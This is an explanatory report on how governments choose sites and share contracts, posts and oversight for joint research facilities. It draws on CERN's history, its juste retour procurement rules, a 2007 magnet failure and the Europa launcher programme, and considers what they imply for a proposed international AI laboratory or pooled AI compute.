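# Where shared research facilities are built, who gets the work, and what this implies for an international AI laboratory or shared AI compute

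## How states share a research facility, and why the site is political

A shared research facility is a laboratory, telescope, reactor or computer that several states pay for together, usually because none of them wants to bear the whole cost. The best-known example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded in Geneva in 1954. The host state is the one where the facility stands, and its law normally applies there. The member states fund the facility and vote in its governing council. Before construction starts, their governments, advised by scientists, have to agree where the facility will stand, which countries' firms will build it, who will run it and who may use it.

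Governments have begun to strike bargains of this kind over artificial intelligence. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes a proposal called "CERN for AI" for a publicly funded international laboratory for AI safety research, with its own data centres and privileged access to commercial companies' models. Other plans would pool compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI models. In July 2026 the European Union opened a €30 billion call for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large AI data centres. About €1 billion had been committed by then, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026). In December seven European countries launched a joint laboratory, with public computing time and €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews'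 *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The laboratory is for frontier AI models in general, and it is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

The host of such a laboratory would gain construction work and skilled jobs, and its law would apply to the machines and perhaps to the models running on them. Contracts may be harder to share out than in physics. The gigafactories' chips will still be American, as Stan notes, so European members can compete only for buildings, power supply, staff posts and computing time, which probably makes the site matter more.

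### What a host gains and what it pays

ESFRI, the forum in which European governments plan research facilities, reviewed past site contests in *How to identify, to compare and to choose the best sites* (2009). The review gives two reasons why countries compete to host a facility: scientific and political reputation, and a possibly significant effect on the regional economy.

Contracts are the easiest part of that effect to measure. *Public procurement in Big Science* (Bastianin and Del Bo, 2020) cites figures from 1992 for CERN, whose site straddles the Swiss-French border. France contributed 17% of the budget and won 33% of the orders by value, while Switzerland contributed 4% and won 24%. The paper also studies 541 firms that registered between 1997 and 2007 to help build CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. French and Swiss firms made up 47% of those that won at least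 one order and 16% of those that won none. A strong home effect remained after adjusting for each firm's size, sector, technical level and number of applications, equivalent to nearly five times the odds of winning for a French or Swiss firm. The effect could arise without favouritism, because a nearby supplier is cheaper to monitor and a distant firm may not find a small contract worth bidding for.

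Some local spending is close to unavoidable. OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023), a survey of facility managers and funders, points out that a project can buy services and hire support staff most cheaply locally. The host may also gain influence over staffing. ESFRI's reviewers saw competition for key positions in the founding team as the first stage of the competition for the site. The host also keeps legal control. French authorities decide whether to grant the full nuclear licence needed by ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in southern France.

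In exchange, the host usually pays more than its ordinary share. At CERN and the European Southern Observatory, which builds telescopes in Chile, contributions follow a formula based on national income. Where members negotiate shares case by case, the host pays what the OECD survey calls a premium. Germany covered 58% of the construction of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg. Europe took on 45% of ITER, and the three hosts of the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope, together took on 55%. The host's share can fall once construction ends. Sweden and Denmark covered nearly half the construction of the European Spallation Source, a neutron facility, but only 15% of its operation. Hosts also carry most of the risk, and their own institutes can suffer. ESFRI records that the French laboratory next to ITER lost money and people to it.

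### The rules that divide a facility among its members

A distribution rule is any rule that spreads sites, contracts, posts or access time among member states. The site is the largest single thing to distribute, and technical merit seldom decides where it goes. Expert panels examined four candidate sites for ITER and three for the European Spallation Source and found all of them suitable, which left the decision to ministers. ESFRI's reviewers concluded that more bidders mean a greater risk of delay, and that negotiators should include compensation for the losing bidders in the talks from the start, since "losers never forget". Compensation can be another facility, a branch office or a programme of work. It can also be a second site that the project does not need, which adds to the cost.

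Juste retour, or geographical return, is the rule that a member state's firms receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the state pays in. It is usually measured by the return coefficient, which is a state's share of contract value divided by its share of contributions. A coefficient of 1 means the two shares are equal. Facilities differ considerably in how strictly they apply the rule. Bastianin and Del Bo describe a strict version at the European Space Agency and a looser one at CERN, and they report that the European Spallation Source's procurement rules do not mention it.

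CERN uses a soft rule to steer contracts toward under-served countries. Suppose the lowest acceptable bid for a contract is 1 million Swiss francs and comes from a country that already has its fair share. CERN then lets the two lowest bidders from under-served countries match that bid, provided that their own bids were no more than 20% above it. A firm that had bid 1.15 million wins if it cuts its price to 1 million, so CERN pays no more than it would have otherwise. But the firm that made the best offer loses the contract, and if this happens often enough, good firms may stop bidding low, or stop bidding altogether. CERN can also split a contract or restrict a tender to firms from under-served countries, which can raise the price directly.

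With an in-kind contribution, a member state supplies a finished component or service instead of cash. In effect this is juste retour settled in advance, because the government normally buys the component from its own industry. This suits members that want their firms to learn from the work, and it keeps the host from getting most of the benefit of everyone's contributions. But it makes the project harder to manage, because parts can arrive late, badly made or not at all, and the parties have to agree what each is worth. ITER's members make 80–90% of their contributions in kind. The managers of the European Spallation Source told the OECD that about 35% was just manageable.

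Reserved posts would guarantee each member a number of staff positions. Formal quotas seem to be rare. None of the facilities in the OECD survey had them, though managers often had trouble when a paying member had few nationals on the staff. Access shares divide the use of the finished facility, such as nights on a telescope or hours on a computer. Their clear advantage is that they add no interfaces (boundaries where separately made parts must fit and work together), because members divide time on the machine rather than the machine itself.

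### Technical authority and safety regulator

Two bodies can stop bad work at a shared facility, and a distribution rule affects them differently. A technical authority has the power to set and enforce design and quality standards for every part of a project, and is normally part of the project's own organization. A safety regulator is a public body, independent of the project, that can refuse permission to build or operate. It often sets hold points, which are stages the project may not pass until the regulator agrees.

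Juste retour and in-kind supply directly affect the technical authority. At ITER each member set up its own agency, which placed contracts with its own suppliers, so a central engineer who rejects a component is in dispute with one of the governments that fund the project. According to the OECD, the scheme nearly failed before ITER strengthened its quality control. A regulator does not depend on the members' votes, but the members choose whose regulator will have jurisdiction when they choose a site. The same event can count against the technical authority and in favour of the regulator, as when a regulator catches a defective part before anyone switches the machine on.

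Chatham House considers CERN's intergovernmental status a strength because it brings privileges and immunities that shield the laboratory from political pressure. The same immunities could keep the host state's inspectors out of an AI laboratory, unless the founding agreement let them in.

### Why members ask for too much

The standard account of this behaviour comes from the study of legislatures, in a field economists call distributive politics. *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981) models a parliament whose districts all share the tax bill, while each project benefits one district. The main prediction is called the "Law of 1/n". As Crowley (2019) summarises it in *The Law of 1/n Revisited*, a legislature with more districts approves projects that are more inefficient.

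The same logic applies to a council of states. Suppose ten members split every bill equally, and an extra site costs 100 and is worth 30 to the country that gets it and nothing to the others. The group as a whole loses 70, but the country that gets the site pays only 10 and so gains 20. Since each member would gain from getting a site, all ten ask for one.

| Extra sites built | Each member pays | Net result, member with a site | Net result, member without | Net result, all ten |
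|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +20 | −10 | −70 |
| 2 | 20 | +10 | −20 | −140 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | −30 | −210 |
| 6 | 60 | −30 | −60 | −420 |
| 10 | 100 | −70 | – | −700 |

If every member gets its own site, each pays 100, gains 30 and ends up 70 worse off. Yet no member has a reason to give up its site alone, because it would save 10 and lose 30. With ten members sharing the bill, each also wants its own site enlarged until an extra euro of spending brings it only ten cents of benefit, whereas a country paying the full bill would stop when an extra euro brought only a euro of benefit. Politicians may also count the spending itself as a benefit to their district, whatever it buys, which gives them even more reason to seek a site and enlarge it.

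The table also shows a weakness in the argument. Six members make a majority of ten, but if they voted themselves six sites they would each lose 30, so a council voting on the whole package would reject it. Reaching the bottom row would require something more, perhaps a custom of approving one another's requests or a unanimity rule that lets each state refuse consent until it gets a site. A fairly simple remedy is to make the host pay a larger share. Once a country has to cover more than 30 of the 100 itself, it no longer wants the extra site. At the 58% that Germany paid for the European XFEL, the host in the example would clearly lose from having the site.

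### Why returns may be the price of having a facility at all

Unlike a district, which cannot opt out of national taxes, a state can decline to join a laboratory. This is the best argument for distribution rules, but the example above leaves it out by assuming that all ten members pay whatever happens.

Suppose instead that the ten are deciding whether to build the main facility, at a cost of 1,000. Seven of them value it at 130 each and three at only 85, for a total of 1,165, so it is worth building. But an equal share is 100, which the three refuse to pay. The other seven would then have to pay about 143 each, so they drop out too, and the facility isn't built. Now suppose the project steers contracts to firms in the three reluctant states. Each state's contracts add 40 to the total cost but are worth only 30 to that state, so they are wasteful on their own. The total cost rises to 1,120,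 or 112 per member. Each of the three now receives 115 in value and each of the seven receives 130, so all ten sign.

A discount would achieve the same end more cheaply. If the three reluctant states paid 80 each, the other seven would pay about 109, everyone would gain, and the project would waste nothing. So reluctant members need some inducement, but contracts are not necessarily the best one. Governments may still prefer contracts because they have to defend the spending at home, and a factory order gives a minister more to point to than a discount does. The funders in the OECD survey judge a proposed facility above all by what it will do for national competitiveness, scientific leadership and wider impact at home.

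There is some statistical evidence that spreading the work wins political support. Brueckner, Craig and Lee (2019), in *Samuelson Meets Federalism*, distinguish pork-barrel spending, which benefits only one district, from spending on a shared good that is made locally, such as a fighter aircraft with parts from many districts. They found that US federal grant programmes from 1983 to 2010 tended to be larger when their money was spread more evenly across states, and across counties within states. This is consistent with spreading money to win support, but the causation could partly run the other way, since a large programme has more money to spread.

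Their theoretical model goes further, implying that spreading production evenly is efficient. It assumes that every place is equally good at the work and that total output is simply the sum of what each place makes. The second assumption is reasonable for research grants but describes a rocket or a reactor poorly, because the parts have to fit together and each new supplier adds an interface. Shared compute probably lies between the two. Chatham House notes that chips and servers are modular, which could let a new laboratory grow faster than past scientific megaprojects did.

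### Delay, cost and oversight

Whether a particular bargain was worthwhile depends on how much delay it caused, how much it cost, and whether it preserved oversight. The delay includes the time members took to agree on a site and any further time added by the way they divided the work. The cost should be compared with that of a single site and open tendering, and should include any compensation paid to losing bidders. Oversight was preserved if the technical authority could reject a member's work and the safety regulator kept its power to refuse.

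None of these is easy to measure, because large scientific projects run late and over budget for many reasons. ITER's components are often the first of their kind, and the Fukushima accident and the Covid-19 pandemic both held up deliveries, so sharing the work does not explain all of its delays. The benefit of sharing work is even harder to measure, since there are no accounts to compare for facilities that were never built because too few states would pay.

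## CERN, 1952 to 2010: choosing Geneva and avoiding a second site

The proposals for an AI laboratory borrow the name of CERN, which has had two contests over where to build. Governments settled the first in about five months. The second, over a much larger accelerator, lasted from 1964 to 1971 and ended only when the project's director found a way to build the machine next to the existing laboratory.

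### Geneva, 1952

The provisional organization's council first met in May 1952 and invited governments to propose sites by the end of July, according to CERN's *Early beginnings*. Switzerland proposed Geneva, Denmark proposed Copenhagen, France proposed Longjumeau, near Paris, and the Netherlands proposed the area around Arnhem, which the war had badly damaged. Nikhef (2024), the Dutch institute for particle physics, writes that the selection criteria seemed tailor-made for Geneva, but then Niels Bohr, the most senior figure in European physics, asked for Copenhagen. Delegates argued for four days in Amsterdam in early October, in what the Dutch representative, Jan Hendrik Bannier, later called an "amazing battle".

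CERN's *Where to build?* attributes Geneva's win to its central location, Swiss neutrality during the war and the international organizations already in the city. These reasons have little to do with physics. Bohr, who already headed the organization's theory group, kept its theoretical work in Copenhagen during the preparations in Geneva. This was a small concession and may have softened Copenhagen's loss.

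The people of Geneva still had to agree, because opponents forced a referendum in the canton. *1954. Le CERN s'installe à Meyrin*, a history by Meyrin, the commune where the laboratory stands, lists the opponents' fears of dangerous emissions, bombing in a future war and, above all, the loss of Swiss neutrality, which had helped Geneva win the site. Supporters replied that the research had no military purpose, that Zurich already had small accelerators in the middle of the city, and that the laboratory would bring money. In late June 1953 the canton voted for the laboratory by 16,539 to 7,332, or about 69%.

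Geneva voted only days before 1 July 1953, the date of the convention that established CERN. Nine countries had signed the convention by the time Physics Today's *European Physics Laboratory* (1953) reported the result of the vote. If Geneva had rejected the laboratory, the members would have had a treaty ready to sign but no site.

### The 300 GeV dispute

By the early 1960s European physicists wanted a proton synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator, that would reach 300 GeV (giga-electronvolts, a unit of particle energy). CERN's largest machine at the time reached 28 GeV. The historian Dominique Pestre's *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s* (1992), the fullest account of what followed, describes a decision that took more than ten years.

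Almost everyone assumed the machine needed a second laboratory. Engineers planned to build the machine on the surface, and a ring 2.4 km across would not easily fit on the crowded, uneven land beside the French-Swiss border. Pestre thinks some largely unspoken assumptions may have mattered more: that it was unwise to put all of Europe's resources in one place, and that it was only fair for another region to benefit. Colin Ramm, who headed a CERN division, argued for Geneva from 1961 but found little support. Studies of the Geneva site tended to confirm what people already believed.

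CERN sent its requirements to the member states in June 1964, and within a year nine of them had offered 22 sites. CERN then asked for one per country, which left ten sites because Italy kept two. To keep the choice technical, the Council appointed a panel of three of its members, all from countries that had not offered a site. They scored each site on many factors, such as flatness, which they measured by the volume of rock builders would have to remove. They grouped the scores under construction, technical operation, and living conditions for staff and their families. The French and Italian sites each got the top mark in two of these categories, and the Greek site came last in all three.

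The Council took note of the report in December 1967 without discussing it. France's site had scored highest, and every other government then sent in criticisms. Belgium objected, correctly, that adding up marks for topography, climate and housing involved a lot of subjective judgement. The panel could perhaps have ruled out a bad site, but no set of weights would have persuaded a government with a good site that another should be chosen.

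Meanwhile, in November 1967, an advisory committee to the German government questioned the project's design, pointing to cheaper ideas from the director of a rival accelerator near Chicago. It withdrew most of its criticisms within a few months. In June 1968 Britain, which paid about a quarter of CERN's budget, refused to take part. Pestre puts this down to Britain's financial difficulties and to politics, including the French veto on its entry to the Common Market, so the site was probably not the reason. The planners responded by lowering the starting energy to 200 GeV and providing only one experimental area at first.

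CERN had planned to choose the site last, so that no government could make it a condition of joining. But when Germany agreed to take part in December 1969, it said it would reconsider if the members did not choose its site at Drensteinfurt. Ministers from the six participating countries were due to meet in late January 1970 to decide, but Germany had the meeting postponed about two days beforehand, apparently because it had realised that its site would not win. CERN's rules gave no state a veto, and its convention let willing members start a programme without the others. But the other participants could hardly go ahead without Germany after already losing Britain.

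### Adams's way out

John Adams, the British engineer in charge of the project, proposed in February 1970 to build the accelerator beside the existing laboratory. His first version had a smaller ring with only half its magnets installed, which would reach 150 GeV and leave room for more later. Within weeks he and his colleagues proposed putting the ring in a tunnel about 30 metres down, where it would hardly disturb the villages and farms above. They also proposed using CERN's existing synchrotron for the protons' first acceleration, which saved about 200 million Swiss francs.

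Physicists liked the site but rejected the lower energy, because they expected the American machine to reach 400 GeV in 1972. So the planners enlarged the ring to 2.2 km across, nearly the width that had supposedly ruled out Geneva. Pestre gives the costs of the earlier plans, and Europhysics News' *Research with CERN 400 GeV Accelerator* (1976) gives the figure the Council approved.

| Plan | Site | Planned energy | Cost, million Swiss francs |
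|---|---|---|---|
| Before Britain's refusal | New laboratory | 300 GeV | 1,776 (1967 prices) |
| June 1969 | New laboratory | 200 GeV, then 300 | 1,335 (1967 prices), or 1,431 (1969 prices) |
| Adams, March 1970 | Beside CERN | 150 GeV, then 300 or more | about 750 |
| Approved, February 1971 | Beside CERN | up to 400 GeV | 1,150 (1971 prices) |

Britain rejoined after a change of government, and only Denmark and Greece stayed out. The approved figure was a ceiling for eight years of work. About 750 million was for the accelerator and 130 million for running it during the programme. The rest was for experiments and contingencies. The machine reached 400 GeV on 17 June 1976, a little over five years after the vote. In December 1976, Europhysics News reported that the final cost might well be lower than the estimate.

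CERN estimates in a short history of the accelerator that the diplomatic dispute held up the project for "a good two years". Fast construction made up the time, and the accelerator was finished in 1976, the year physicists had proposed in 1963. But Europe was still about four years behind the Americans.

The approved plan was 281 million francs cheaper than the 1969 plan for a new laboratory, even before allowing for inflation, and it provided a more powerful machine. The deadlock therefore probably saved money, though only because it made people reconsider an option they had dismissed. This judgment relies partly on hindsight, since the physicists' committee had considered using the old synchrotron in 1966 and rejected the idea because the work would disrupt experiments and save little. Still, the belief that a new facility ought to go to a new region seems to have kept CERN from studying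 the cheapest site properly for several years.

The compromise still led to some duplication. According to CERN's *A two-stage rocket*, the accelerator got its own 412-hectare site in France, and for some years CERN was two laboratories, each with its own administration and director-general. They had merged again by the end of 1976.

### How CERN spreads its contracts

The German committee that questioned the accelerator's design also wanted juste retour at CERN, meaning contracts for each member state in proportion to its contribution. CERN has kept to a looser rule than the European Space Agency's, and how much CERN's rule can cost depends on its details.

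Under CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025), CERN starts balancing supply contracts among member states before firms quote prices. It checks that each firm is technically and financially fit for the work, and the number of firms it invites from a country depends partly on that country's contribution and return coefficient. A member state is "poorly balanced" if its coefficient for supplies is below 1. Horridge (2023), in a presentation on CERN's procurement, notes that the calculation covers the previous four calendar years. For services, the threshold is 0.40.

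For contracts above 100,000 francs, the lowest bid that meets the requirements wins if the goods come from a poorly balanced state. If they come from a well-balanced state, the two lowest bidders from poorly balanced states may match the price, provided their bids are within 20% of it. The cheaper of the two gets the first chance. A bid is classified by where the goods are made, not by the firm's nationality, and at least 60% of the contract's value must come from poorly balanced states.

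Suppose four qualified firms bid to supply vacuum pumps, and that France is well balanced while Germany, Poland and Sweden are not.

| Origin of the pumps | Bid, million francs | Above the lowest bid | Cut needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.00 | – | – |
| Germany | 5.40 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Poland | 5.90 | 18% | 0.90 |
| Sweden | 5.95 | 19% | No right to match |

CERN first asks the German bidder to come down to 5 million. If it refuses, CERN asks the Polish bidder, which wins if it agrees. If both refuse, the French bidder gets the contract, because the Swedish bidder is third in line and is not asked. In every case CERN pays 5 million. But the Polish firm would have to cut its price by about 15% to win, and may then be tempted to economise on the work. To guard against this, CERN requires the reduced offer to meet the full specification, and it can reject a price so low that it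 puts the contract at risk.

CERN can instead split the contract by asking bidders from poorly balanced states to come as close as they can to the lowest price, then dividing the order among them. The French bidder would get nothing, even though its bid was the lowest. If the German firm lowered its price for the whole order to 5.2 million and the Polish firm to 5.3 million, and CERN gave each firm half the order, it would pay 5.25 million, 5% more than the French bid.

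These rules have not evened out the returns. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*, which covers the year from March 2026, lists 24 of 36 full and associate members as poorly balanced for supplies. France and Switzerland, the two host states, are well balanced. CERN's target is fairly modest. Its *Annual Procurement Report 2025* counts it as a success that only two members averaged below 0.4 over four years.

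The bigger drawback may be delay. In a presentation on reforming the rules, CERN (2024) acknowledged that procedures meant to raise every member's return were slow and discouraged firms from bidding. Some of the financial thresholds that triggered them dated from 1965. The Council raised the thresholds in June 2024, which let CERN make 65 purchases in 2025 through a procedure that typically takes three months instead of nine.

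### The magnets that failed in 2007

CERN's purchasing rule covers what it buys. For the Large Hadron Collider, it also received finished components from other laboratories, including Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago. Fermilab supplied "inner triplets", sets of three magnets that focus the beams on either side of each collision point.

On 27 March 2007 one of these magnets broke during a pressure test in the collider's tunnel, but nobody was hurt. Fermilab (2007) explained the cause within days. The magnet's heavy inner part, the cold mass, sits inside an insulating vessel on supports made of glass cloth and epoxy. Unequal pressure on its two ends pushes the cold mass lengthwise. The designers had left this force out of their calculations, and nobody noticed in four design reviews. According to ScienceBlog's *Catastrophic Magnet Failure at CERN’s New Accelerator*, the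 supports gave way at 20 atmospheres. This was the magnets' design pressure, and the acceptance test was supposed to go up to 25.

The day after the test, engineers at CERN and Fermilab separately calculated that the supports were too weak. The flaw was in the design, so every triplet Fermilab had assembled needed repair, nine including a spare, according to Fermilab's *Preparations for Magnet Repairs Proceed*. The engineers fitted four metal cartridges to two magnets in each triplet to take the lengthwise force. By September the repaired triplets were back in the tunnel and the first of them had passed pressure tests, as CERN's *Triplets pass their pressure test* reported.

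The repair took about six months. The cost is less clear, because Fermilab and CERN were still negotiating who would pay what when Physics Today's *Multiple problems push LHC start to next spring* covered the work. The magnets were only one of several reasons the collider's start slipped from November 2007 to the following spring. CERN also had to repair a leak, and workers found that other supports around the ring did not meet safety specifications.

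This looks mostly like an ordinary engineering error that a single laboratory could easily have made, rather than a result of dividing the work between laboratories. Fermilab designed the vessels and did the final assembly, so the fault was not a mismatch between two suppliers' parts. Both laboratories confirmed the fault in a day once they looked, so finding it did not require special knowledge.

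Dividing the work between laboratories may still have made the fault harder to catch. The lengthwise force depends on what each end of a magnet connects to, and a supplier thousands of kilometres away could overlook that more easily than the team assembling the whole machine. It was also the second such failure, after a heat exchanger inside another Fermilab magnet collapsed in a pressure test in November 2006, according to TapRooT's *Monday Accident & Lessons Learned*. The two laboratories also had to negotiate who would pay for the repair, which a single laboratory would not have had to do.

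CERN had missed the flaw before the failure, but its technical authority held up well afterwards. It tested the magnets in place before running the collider and took charge of the redesign and repair, although the parts came from a major foreign partner. Fermilab noted that CERN also brought in reviewers from French and American laboratories. The United States, unlike CERN's member states, had no vote in the CERN Council, which may have made it easier for CERN to insist on taking charge.

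### Who oversees radiation safety

Extending the laboratory into France had put CERN under two sets of radiation rules. France had agreements with it dating from 1972 and 2000, and Switzerland had one from 1993. CERN (2010) told its Council that its installations were technically a single unit and now needed a single set of rules. In practice, the French nuclear safety authority took the lead on the collider while the Swiss authorities followed the process (Roy 2007, *Licensing procedure for LHC*). French law did not class CERN as a basic nuclear installation, the category that covers facilities such as reactors.

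France, Switzerland and CERN signed a joint agreement in November 2010, which took effect in September 2011. It gave the two host states their first common legal basis for overseeing the laboratory, according to *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), from the French authority ASN. CERN writes its own safety rules, and the French and Swiss authorities certify that these give people as much protection as national law would. The three parties meet at least twice a year. Inspectors normally agree the dates and topics of their site visits with CERN beforehand, but they can arrange extra visits if circumstances require. CERN must report any significant event immediately.

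This is weaker than ordinary regulation in some respects. The articles on meetings and visits require CERN to respond to the authorities' requests, but not necessarily to comply with them. If the parties cannot settle a disagreement about what the agreement means, it goes first to the president of CERN's own Council and then to an arbitrator. Either host state can still take measures to protect its security, which may include asking CERN to suspend operations.

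The hosts also have practical leverage, because CERN needs their permits to import or export radioactive material and relies on them to dispose of its radioactive waste. The agreement requires CERN to divide this waste fairly between France and Switzerland by quantity, radioactivity and toxicity.

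## European rockets, 1960 to 2005: Europa's divided stages and Ariane's lead agency

CERN had the authority to take charge when Fermilab's magnets failed. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), which seven governments created in the early 1960s to build a satellite launcher called Europa, had very little such authority. It put no satellites into orbit in a decade, according to a historical study by the European Space Agency (ESA). Europa's replacement, Ariane, involved many of the same countries but had one national agency in charge, and its first flight, in 1979, succeeded. The comparison suggests that sharing out the parts of a single machine does harm, but the two projects also differed in funding, experience and political support.

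### Three stages from three countries

Europa began as a way to reuse a British missile. Britain cancelled Blue Streak, a liquid-fuelled ballistic missile, in April 1960 because it was expensive and vulnerable to a surprise attack. Britain had already spent about £60 million on it. Krige (1993) argues in *The launch of ELDO* that political aims did far more than technical realities to shape the plan to turn the missile into the first stage of a European launcher. Harold Macmillan's government wanted something to show for the money and hoped to join the Common Market. France agreed to build the second stage. Germany joined on condition that its industry got "an adequate share of the work", and received the third stage.

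Italy held out longer. Edoardo Amaldi, a physicist who had helped found CERN, told an Anglo-French delegation in September 1961 that the plan compared badly with CERN, where engineers from every member had designed the machines together and firms had competed for contracts. Under the rocket plan, governments would allot the work in advance, for historical or political reasons. He also expected disputes when three stages and a satellite from four countries did not fit together. Amaldi had an Italian space programme to protect, but engineers elsewhere made similar objections, according to *A History of the European Space Agency* (Krige and Russo, 2000). Their governments overruled them, and Italy joined with responsibility for the test satellite. According to *A Vertical Empire*, a history of British rocketry, Italy's share also included the fairing, which protects a satellite during the ascent.

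| Member | Work | Share of cost at first | Share from 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | First stage (Blue Streak) | 38.79% | 27% |
| France | Second stage (Coralie) | 23.93% | 25% |
| West Germany | Third stage (Astris) | 22.01% | 27% |
| Italy | Test satellite and fairing | 9.78% | 12% |
| Belgium | Ground station for guidance and tracking | 2.85% | 9%, jointly with the Netherlands |
| Netherlands | Telemetry (radio data from the rocket in flight) | 2.64% | see Belgium |
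| Australia | Launch range at Woomera | No cash | No cash |

Britain originally expected to pay 25%, but offered a third because more than half of the money would go on Blue Streak. Its share rose again when several smaller countries stayed out. Like the host of a laboratory, it paid a premium for a project that, at least in the early years, mostly employed its own engineers.

### A secretariat with little control

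ELDO had a secretariat in Paris, but the governments controlled most of the contracts. *The history of ELDO* (De Maria, 1993) explains that the founding convention let each government place the contracts for its own part of the rocket, under its own procedures and at ELDO's expense. The secretariat could legally place contracts too, but only with the consent of the government on whose territory the firm would work. This was partly because British and French firms were already working under national contracts when the members signed the convention, and Britain had to keep its Blue Streak teams together until enough countries had ratified it.

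The Secretariat was also understaffed. Governments had lent it only 53 staff by the end of 1962, and it had about 180 in 1965. Countries new to rocketry tended to forward their contractors' requests to the Secretariat in Paris without checking them, so its staff had to deal with problems that a more experienced national agency would have caught.

It also struggled to get information. The stages of a rocket must separate at exactly the right moment, and vibration in one can break equipment in another, so whoever puts them together needs detailed drawings and test results from every supplier. The historian Stephen Johnson writes in *The Secret of Apollo* that ELDO's members gave the Secretariat as little access to such data as they could. Each hoped to learn from its neighbours' technology while protecting its own. The members had formally agreed that any of them could use the programme's technical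 knowledge free of charge for its own space work. This may have made firms more guarded, since a competitor could benefit from whatever they handed over.

Johnson argues more broadly that American rocket builders had learned, from their own failures, to manage a vehicle as a single system. They tested every component for vibration, traced parts from the factory to the launch pad, and paid particular attention to interfaces, where faults are often as trivial as a mismatched connector. ELDO adopted some of these methods, but haphazardly, and it could not apply them consistently because it lacked authority over the firms.

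The arrangement also gave governments little incentive to control costs. Under the original shares, if the German stage went 10 million over budget, Germany would pay 2.2 million of the excess and the other members would pay the rest, while most of the money would go to German firms. The same incentive makes each of ten members want its own site when all ten split the bill. Hermann Bondi, who headed ELDO's sister organisation for scientific satellites, later called ELDO "a perfect machinery" for raising costs.

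In 1968 Italy proposed that each state should pay for technical overruns on its own territory. The Secretariat and the ELDO Council resisted because ministers had decided in 1966 to give the Secretariat more control over firms, and the Italian plan would have returned responsibility to governments. Their objection was reasonable, but a government has more reason to supervise its firms if it pays for their mistakes. In April 1969 Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands agreed to pay for delays and faults caused by their own firms.

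### Why the plan was hard to change

ELDO kept its accounts in a unit then worth one US dollar. Krige and Russo's figures show how quickly the estimates rose, although the 1966 increase came partly from adding new work.

| Date | Estimated total cost, million units | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 196 | Europa I, for low orbits |
| 1965 | 335 | Europa I |
| July 1966 | 626 | Europa I, extra motors for high orbits, a new guidance system and an equatorial launch base |
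| May 1968 | 710–770 | The 1966 programme, before cuts |

Some of this growth was normal for a new rocket. Britain had privately allowed for a 30% overrun from the start, and three of its partners had little or no experience of space technology. But the division of work made savings harder to find, because almost any cut took a task away from a particular country.

The clearest case came in early 1965, when France proposed abandoning Europa I and going straight to a more powerful rocket. A working group calculated that this would save at most 130 million units out of 455 million and leave teams in several countries with little to do for three to five years. Most of its members preferred to leave out the French second stage and put the German third stage directly on Blue Streak. They expected this two-stage rocket to be slightly better than the successful American Thor Delta and to save about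 50 million units. The French members refused because French firms would have lost work and France would have had no important part in the first orbital flights.

The simpler rocket might not have worked. *A Vertical Empire* points out that the German stage was the least developed part of Europa. But the proposal would have removed a stage that later failed twice and one of the interfaces between national stages. The working group had an engineering case for the proposal, but the members rejected it largely because of where the work would go.

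Britain threatened to withdraw in 1966, doubting that Europa would be worth its cost. To keep Britain in, the other members cut its share of the costs to 27%. Ministers also promised each member industrial work worth at least 80% of its contribution, an early form of the return rule that ESA later adopted. Italy agreed to pay more in exchange for leading the work on one of the new motors. France agreed to stay only if Europa used its new launch base at Kourou, in French Guiana, so Australia's offer of a site at Darwin was rejected.

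Two years later the Secretariat drew up an austerity plan that saved 45 million units. Most of the cuts fell on the Italian test satellite and Belgian tracking equipment, because work elsewhere was too far advanced to stop. Both countries asked for other work in compensation. In December 1968 Britain and Italy refused to approve the next year's budget, and ELDO had to release money one month at a time.

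### The flights

The early launches, when Britain was testing its stage alone, went well. Every launch took place at Woomera except the last, which used the new base at Kourou. ELDO never launched an F10.

| Flight | Date | Working stages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | June 1964 | First | Ended six seconds early after fuel sloshed in the tanks |
| F2, F3 | October 1964, March 1965 | First | Successful |
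| F4 | May 1966 | First, with dummy upper stages | Aborted after about two minutes, probably unnecessarily |
| F5 | November 1966 | First, with dummy upper stages | Successful |
| F6/1, F6/2 | August and December 1967 | First and second | Second stage malfunctioned both times |
| F7 | November 1968 | All three | Third stage stopped after five seconds |
| F8 | July 1969 | All three | Failed |
| F9 | June 1970 | All three | Fairing did not come off, so the satellite missed orbit |
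| F11 | November 1971 | All three | Broke up after about 150 seconds |

Johnson writes that every flight that tried to integrate the stages failed. This is true of the flights with working upper stages, but mismatches between the countries' stages did not necessarily cause each failure. After the two losses in 1967, French investigators wanted to replace Coralie's power units, autopilot and sequencer with equipment France had already tested for other uses, and they asked for major improvements to the stage's electrical systems. The F7 failure apparently came from a helium leak and strong vibration in the German stage. Both cases look more like the faults of inexperienced builders than a mismatch between stages.

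France at first wanted to redesign Coralie thoroughly, which would have delayed the next flight by at least a year. The committee that reviewed the French findings preferred to fly a slightly modified version, partly because any delay would leave less time to deal with problems in the third stage. Coralie then worked as expected on F7.

### The loss of F11

F11 was the first flight of Europa II, the version with an extra motor for high orbits. It left Kourou on 5 November 1971 and flew normally for 130 seconds. Then several things went wrong at once, including a guidance computer failure. The rocket tilted gradually to the right and broke up 20 seconds later.

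ELDO appointed a commission under General Robert Aubinière, its incoming Secretary General and the head of the French space agency, CNES. The commission examined ELDO's management as well as the wreck, and reported in May 1972. It concluded that the main problem was the Secretariat's limited technical authority, which stemmed from the founders' insistence that national agencies place the contracts. ELDO had no central team responsible for making the parts work together. Contracts lacked complete specifications, some basic technical documents did not exist, and firms treated ELDO's staff as bureaucrats.

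The most striking evidence was the wiring in the third stage, where one firm, MBB, made the upper part of the electrical system and another, ERNO, made the lower part. The wiring between the two parts broke basic rules, such as keeping power cables away from signal cables and providing proper screening and earthing. When cables run too close together, a changing current in one can create a false signal in the other. The commission thought such faults had probably stopped the computer. No one had taken responsibility for the connection, including ASAT, the consortium both firms were working for.

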